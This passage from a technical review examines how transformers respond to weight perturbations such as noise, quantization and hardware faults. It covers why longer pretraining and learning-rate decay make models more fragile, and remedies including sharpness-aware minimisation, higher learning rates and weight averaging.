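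The same caution applies to the language-model experiments. A single pair of copies can show that a tiny change sometimes leads to different predictions, but not how often that happens or whether the change tends to help or hurt. The 35.7% figure describes one checkpoint in one run, and the weaker response in the third run shows how much such figures can vary.

### A different solution or only a delay

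A perturbation may also change when a network generalises rather than whether it does. Lin and Wang (2026) tested this in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* by briefly raising or lowering weight decay during training, which changes the training rule and so affects the weights only indirectly. They trained 239,260 branches from the saved states of 70 runs on modular addition and two kinds of parity problem.

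In one parity run, the network fitted its training data by epoch 375 but took more than 9,000 further epochs to reach 95% accuracy on new data. Changes to weight decay before about epoch 5,000 had no consistent effect on this delay, and many led to solutions separated from the original run's solution by a loss barrier. After about epoch 5,500, stronger decay made the network generalise earlier and weaker decay made it generalise later. The barriers fell towards zero, so the changes affected when the network reached much the same solution. Accuracy on new data was still at chance level at the time of this shift.

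Lin and Wang measured each barrier when both networks had reached the same test accuracy. Comparing them at the same epoch could have made a delay look like a different solution. Delays also matter in experiments with a fixed time limit, such as Ootani's, where training lasted at most 1,500 epochs. Some runs that appeared to lose the ability to grok there may only have needed more training.

### When training repairs the damage

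In *Off-Distribution Generalization of Transformers for Shortest Paths*, Wang, Westover and Zhao built a transformer by hand to find the shortest path between two points in a network. Each layer adds the points that are one connection further away, and the output depends on how many layers it takes to reach the target. The transformer's mean squared error was below 0.000001. When they perturbed some of its weights, the loss became high, but gradient descent lowered it again.

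They conclude that gradient descent can find this solution to some extent. A low loss alone does not show that training restored the original weights or method, since it might have found another way to solve the task. In the earlier repair of OLMo-1B's super weight, for example, training recovered most of the lost performance with very different weights. Recovery also depends on the function, and it is unlikely for Chiang and Cholak's hand-built PARITY network because the loss oscillates rapidly.

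Hardware faults provide less controlled examples of both repair and lasting change. Some faulty chips return wrong results without reporting an error. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, trained identical large language models on healthy and faulty machines. Within a single step, the error in the gradient never exceeded about 5% of the gradient's length. Over many steps, the two sets of weights drifted apart, but the pretraining loss stayed similar. During fine-tuning, most faulty machines produced models that performed about as well as those from healthy ones, but on some machines the loss suddenly rose, and in some cases the fault ruined the weights completely.

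Altenbernd (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, injected faults while training smaller language models, with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Some faults raised the loss only briefly, while others permanently changed the weights. Detecting a suspicious update and recomputing that step largely prevented the damage.

The size of the first disturbance does not reliably predict which of these will happen. *TrainSDC* (2026) notes that some large errors fade, while others bias later updates and do lasting harm. Recovery may also be slow. *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (2026) perturbed a small transformer that predicts text one character at a time, and found that under ordinary training the loss stayed elevated for a long time afterwards. A controller that monitored training and intervened when training became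 unstable reduced the peak damage and shortened the recovery.

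## Does longer training make a transformer more fragile, and can this be prevented?

Language models trained on more text often lose more performance when their weights are later changed. Much of this fragility seems to come from lowering the learning rate at the end of training rather than from the extra text. Several training methods reduce the damage, but they usually make the model slightly worse before the change.

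### The same noise after more training

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, then added Gaussian noise to the trained weights. The noise on each weight had a standard deviation γ times that of the distribution from which the weight's initial value was drawn. For example, if γ is 0.1 and the initial standard deviation is 0.02, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.002, however large the weights grew during training.

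For any given γ, the noise raised perplexity more in models trained on more tokens. Springer and colleagues call this progressive sensitivity. Longer training always lowered perplexity before the noise was added, but perplexity measured after the noise first fell and then rose as the number of training tokens grew.

Suppose three models, in order of training length, have losses of 3.60, 3.50 and 3.45 nats, and noise adds 0.05, 0.10 and 0.25. Their losses are then 3.65, 3.60 and 3.70, so the model that was best before the noise is now the worst. This reversal is known as catastrophic overtraining. With stronger noise, the loss after noise starts to rise after fewer training tokens, while with weak noise the rise may not appear until training is very long.

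Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, had a similar effect. At a fixed learning rate, 30-million-parameter models lost more of their skill on web text if they had trained longer. Choosing the best learning rate for each model helps if smaller steps are enough for longer-trained models. Even with the best learning rate, longer pretraining eventually raised perplexity on web text for four of six fine-tuning datasets, and on the new task for two.

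The turning point also appeared in OLMo-1B, at about 2.5 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test than the version trained on 2.3 trillion. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

### When learning more adds more damage than it removes

Springer and colleagues explain progressive sensitivity with a deep linear network of two d × d matrices, trained to reproduce a fixed matrix that stretches d perpendicular directions by different factors. Starting from small random weights, the network learns these directions one at a time, beginning with the one stretched most.

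Learning a direction of strength s lowers the loss by s². But it also enlarges the weights, and larger weights in one matrix amplify noise in the other. If every weight receives noise of standard deviation γ, this adds 2dγ²s to the expected loss. The net change is

(2dγ² − s)s,

so learning the direction does more harm than good once s is below 2dγ². With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, that threshold is 0.5. Learning a direction of strength 2 lowers the noisy loss by 3, while learning one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. If γ is halved, the threshold falls to 0.125, and learning the weaker direction helps after all.

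The theory treats fine-tuning as learning new strengths for the same directions. If pretraining never reached a direction, its strength stays at zero, which adds s² to the error on the original task, where s is the strength that task requires. If pretraining did learn the direction, fine-tuning can move its strength from s to a new value s′, which adds (s′ − s)² instead. For s = 1 and s′ = 3, the added error is 4 rather than 1. Penalising movement away from the pretrained network delays the turning point but leaves the new task partly unlearned.

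In this theory, progressive sensitivity can arise even though the learning rate never falls. But the argument does not carry over directly to transformers, because layer normalisation can cancel the effect of larger weights.

### More text or a lower learning rate?

Most training runs lower the learning rate towards the end, which may itself make a model more fragile. Gradient descent with learning rate η is stable only up to a curvature of 2/η. Lowering η from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises this limit from 2,000 to 20,000, so training can settle into much narrower valleys in the loss. The limit is only a rough guide for AdamW, which rescales every step.

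Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) tested this explanation in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* by rounding the weights of saved checkpoints to 3 or 4 bits. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, the damage from rounding stayed fairly level over about ten trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, then rose sharply when the rate fell.

They also trained a 160-million-parameter model on up to 100 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate at several points to produce models with different amounts of training. Each time, the damage from rounding rose sharply as the rate fell, and ended at a similar level regardless of the number of tokens. The trace of the Hessian followed the same pattern. Since these runs shared their earlier training, they are good evidence that the falling rate causes much of the fragility.

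The evidence from larger models is less clear. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, measured sensitivity as how much very weak noise changed a model's predictions. In a 14-million-parameter model, this measure closely tracked the largest Hessian eigenvalue. In SmolLM3, it stayed level until the learning rate fell. Sensitivity then rose, as did the loss of general skills after fine-tuning. But when they continued SmolLM3's training for 2,000 steps with and without lowering the learning rate, sensitivity changed similarly in both runs. They suspect that the runs were too short or that the change of training text interfered.

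Springer and colleagues had lowered the learning rate to zero in every small model, so the final rate cannot explain their result. However, they used a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually over the whole run, so a run ten times as long also spends ten times as many steps at low rates. With this schedule, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also found that rounding damage grew with the number of training tokens. When the rate stayed constant and fell only at the end, the damage grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and did not grow in a 160-million-parameter model.

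The amount of training text may still matter when it is very large relative to the model's size. Watts and colleagues found that rounding did more damage after longer training, even when the learning rate fell only in the last 10% of the run. The table compares the longest training in each study.

| Study | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Did longer training increase the damage? |
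|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springer and colleagues | 30 million | up to 128 billion | about 4,300 | Yes |
| Watts and colleagues | 60 million | up to 192 billion | 3,200 | Yes |
| Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, late fall in rate | 70 million | up to 100 billion | about 1,400 | Slightly |
| Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, late fall in rate | 160 million | up to 100 billion | about 600 | No |

The same pattern would explain why OLMo-1B reached a turning point at roughly 2,000 tokens per parameter, while the 7-billion-parameter model had not reached one at about 400. The comparison is loose because the studies used different schedules and perturbations. The top two rows also come from overlapping research teams.

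Fine-tuning experiments by Altıntaş and colleagues offer some independent support. Longer pretraining did not consistently make language models more stable against perturbations, and sometimes made them less stable, but it did improve stability in small image classifiers.

### Why PARITY follows a different course

Transformers trained on PARITY become fragile suddenly. In the 39 runs on 25-bit strings, sharpness jumped when the loss fell, then partly declined. Hahn and Rofin also tracked the size of the weights and the layer-norm blowup, which rose slightly but abruptly as the networks learned the function. Weight decay then shrank the weights while the blowup grew exponentially, offsetting the smaller weights and leaving sharpness little changed. Without weight decay, sharpness eventually fell further, but even after 100,000 steps it remained far above the level that networks quickly reach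 on less sensitive functions.

A network that has not learned PARITY can do no better than give nearly the same answer to every string, and small weight changes barely affect that answer. Once it has learned the function, it must respond to every bit, but it has nothing further to learn, so more training only changes how it carries out the same calculation. A language model, by contrast, keeps learning rarer and weaker patterns, and in the linear theory each one adds another way for weight noise to harm the model.

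Sharpness changes differently during training on other tasks. The trace of the Hessian fell and then rose again when a transformer learned to infer linear relationships, while relative flatness improved when another grokked modular arithmetic. The pattern depends on what the model still has to learn, the learning-rate schedule and the measure of sharpness.

### Rounding as a perturbation

Rounding is the most common perturbation of finished models. A common 4-bit method divides the weights into groups of 128 and spaces 15 levels evenly between plus and minus the largest weight in the group. If the weights follow a bell curve, the largest is typically about 2.8 standard deviations from zero, so neighbouring levels are 0.4 standard deviations apart. The rounding error then has a standard deviation of 0.4/√12, or about 12% of the weights' standard deviation. The same calculation gives 27% for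 3 bits and 0.6% for 8 bits.

If the trained weights are about as large as they were at the start of training, 4-bit rounding is comparable to noise with γ = 0.12 in the experiments by Springer and colleagues. Rofin and colleagues used far smaller noise, with a standard deviation of 0.00001. For weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, the rounding error would be over 200 times as large as that noise. Curvature at the trained weights may therefore be a poor guide to rounding damage, although curvature and damage both rose in SmolLM3 when the learning rate fell.

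Many rounding methods also do less harm than random noise of equal size, because they choose the rounded weights to keep each layer's output close to the original. But 4-bit rounding still raised the loss by 0.14 nats, and so perplexity by 15%, in the 60-million-parameter models that Watts and colleagues trained on 24 billion tokens. Rounding did much more damage after longer training.

Rounding does not necessarily make a model more sensitive to further changes. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) added noise to code-writing models before and after rounding, and the rounded versions generally tolerated it better. The 2-billion-parameter model, one of three CodeGen models tested, was an exception.

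### Pretraining for flatness

A remedy can protect a model's loss on the original kind of text, its performance on the new task, or its wider skills, and protecting one does not necessarily protect the others. The experiments on small language models mostly measured loss on held-out text similar to the original training data, which tests generalisation only to that kind of text.

Watts and colleagues pretrained models of 20, 60 and 150 million parameters with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). SAM's advantage over AdamW after fine-tuning grew with the number of training tokens. The advantage persisted when the models compared had the same loss before fine-tuning, so SAM does not help merely by slowing training down. At 24 billion tokens, 4-bit rounding caused 0.08 nats of damage with SAM, compared with 0.14 with AdamW. In the longest runs, the damage with SAM was between a third and a half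 of AdamW's. The SAM models also tolerated Gaussian noise better.

SAM reduced the curvature along the direction in which fine-tuning moved the weights, which supports the idea that flatness explains the benefit. However, the quadratic formula usually overestimated the damage and became less accurate after longer pretraining, so it was more useful as a rough upper limit than as a forecast.

SAM roughly doubles the computation per step, but using it only in the last 10% of training, while the learning rate falls, adds about 10% to the total. In a 60-million-parameter model, this kept much of SAM's benefit.

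A larger test took OLMo-2-1B, already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it with SAM on another 50 billion. The resulting model's average benchmark score was 42.9, compared with 43.2 for ordinary training. Its drop in score was 22% to 35% smaller than the ordinary model's after fine-tuning on mathematics or instructions, and 40% smaller after 4-bit rounding. The benchmarks test broader skills than text prediction, so SAM's protection extends beyond the original loss. However, SAM brought no improvement after fine-tuning on music data.

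### Changing the learning rate or averaging the weights

Keeping the learning rate higher needs no extra computation. In 60-million-parameter models, Watts and colleagues reduced both forgetting and rounding damage by raising the peak rate, even to ten times the value that gave the lowest original loss. Shortening the final fall in the rate also helped. The original loss was lowest when the fall took 20% of training, but models forgot least when it took 5%, the shortest period tested.

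A higher learning rate does not always make the unrounded model worse. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that peak rates of 0.001 and 0.003 gave a 160-million-parameter model a similar loss before rounding, but 0.003 gave a lower loss afterwards.

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, never lowered the learning rate during pre-training. Compared with the best schedule that lowered it, this raised the loss on held-out text by 0.071 nats in a model with 1 billion parameters and by 0.127 nats in one with 8 billion. After fine-tuning, however, the average benchmark score was 0.3 points higher for the smaller model and 1.1 points higher for the larger. The smaller model's gain is slight, and the experiment did not include models with 100 million parameters or fewer.

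Another option is to keep the learning rate constant and average the weights of several checkpoints. In the 160-million-parameter model, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that the average was less accurate than models whose learning rate had fallen, but had a lower loss than any of them after rounding to 3 bits. Averaging requires stored checkpoints but no further training, and is useful mainly for models that will be rounded.

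Stronger weight decay also reduced rounding damage, though less than a higher learning rate did. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026), models trained with stronger weight decay improved more with fine-tuning, sometimes despite starting out worse. This seems to conflict with the PARITY results, where networks trained without weight decay ended up less sharp. The type of perturbation may explain the difference, because the gaps between rounding levels shrink with the weights, while the noise that Hahn and Rofin added stayed at 0.02.

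Someone who receives a finished model can still choose how to fine-tune it. Rofin and colleagues found that four models with about 1 billion parameters kept more of their general skills when fine-tuned at a lower learning rate, even when they reached the same training loss on the new task. Equal training loss does not guarantee equal performance on new examples of that task. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tests two other methods, shifting gradually from the original training loss to the new one and continuing to mix in original training examples. In OLMo-1B, both reduced the harm from long pretraining while keeping strong performance on the new task.

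### Training with noise or with rounded weights

Adding fresh noise to the weights at each training step should also favour flat solutions, because the average increase in loss from noise grows with the trace of the Hessian.

*Jacobian-guided Noise Injection for Quantization Robustness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the network's derivatives to guide the noise. Before rounding, Qwen2.5-3B trained this way scored about as well as or better than the ordinary version on seven benchmarks. In a separate model for images and text, the activations in every layer had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the originals after rounding. But that model used 15-bit precision, far finer than 4 bits, and similar activations do not guarantee correct answers. Qwen2.5-3B is also about thirty times as large as the largest transformers counted as small here, so these results are weak evidence about small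 transformers.

Training can also use rounded weights from the start, so that the network adapts to them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran 268 such experiments in *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training*, mainly with models of 74 to 595 million parameters. They measured the effect of rounding as the difference in final loss between a model trained with it and one trained without it, using training loss as an estimate of loss on new text.

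With 4-bit weights, this penalty rose by 43% on average when the number of training tokens increased from 10 to 100 billion, so training with rounded weights does not stop the penalty from growing with longer training. It fell by 51% between the smallest and largest models. In a 145-million-parameter model with 4-bit weights and activations, an eightfold change in the peak learning rate hardly altered the penalty.

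The penalty is nevertheless small compared with the benefit of training on more text. According to the formulas fitted by Chen and colleagues, rounding the weights of a 74-million-parameter model to 4 bits in groups of 128 raises the loss by 0.031 nats after 10 billion training tokens and by 0.044 after 100 billion. Over the same range, the loss without rounding falls by about 0.28 nats, so the longer-trained model is still clearly better after rounding.
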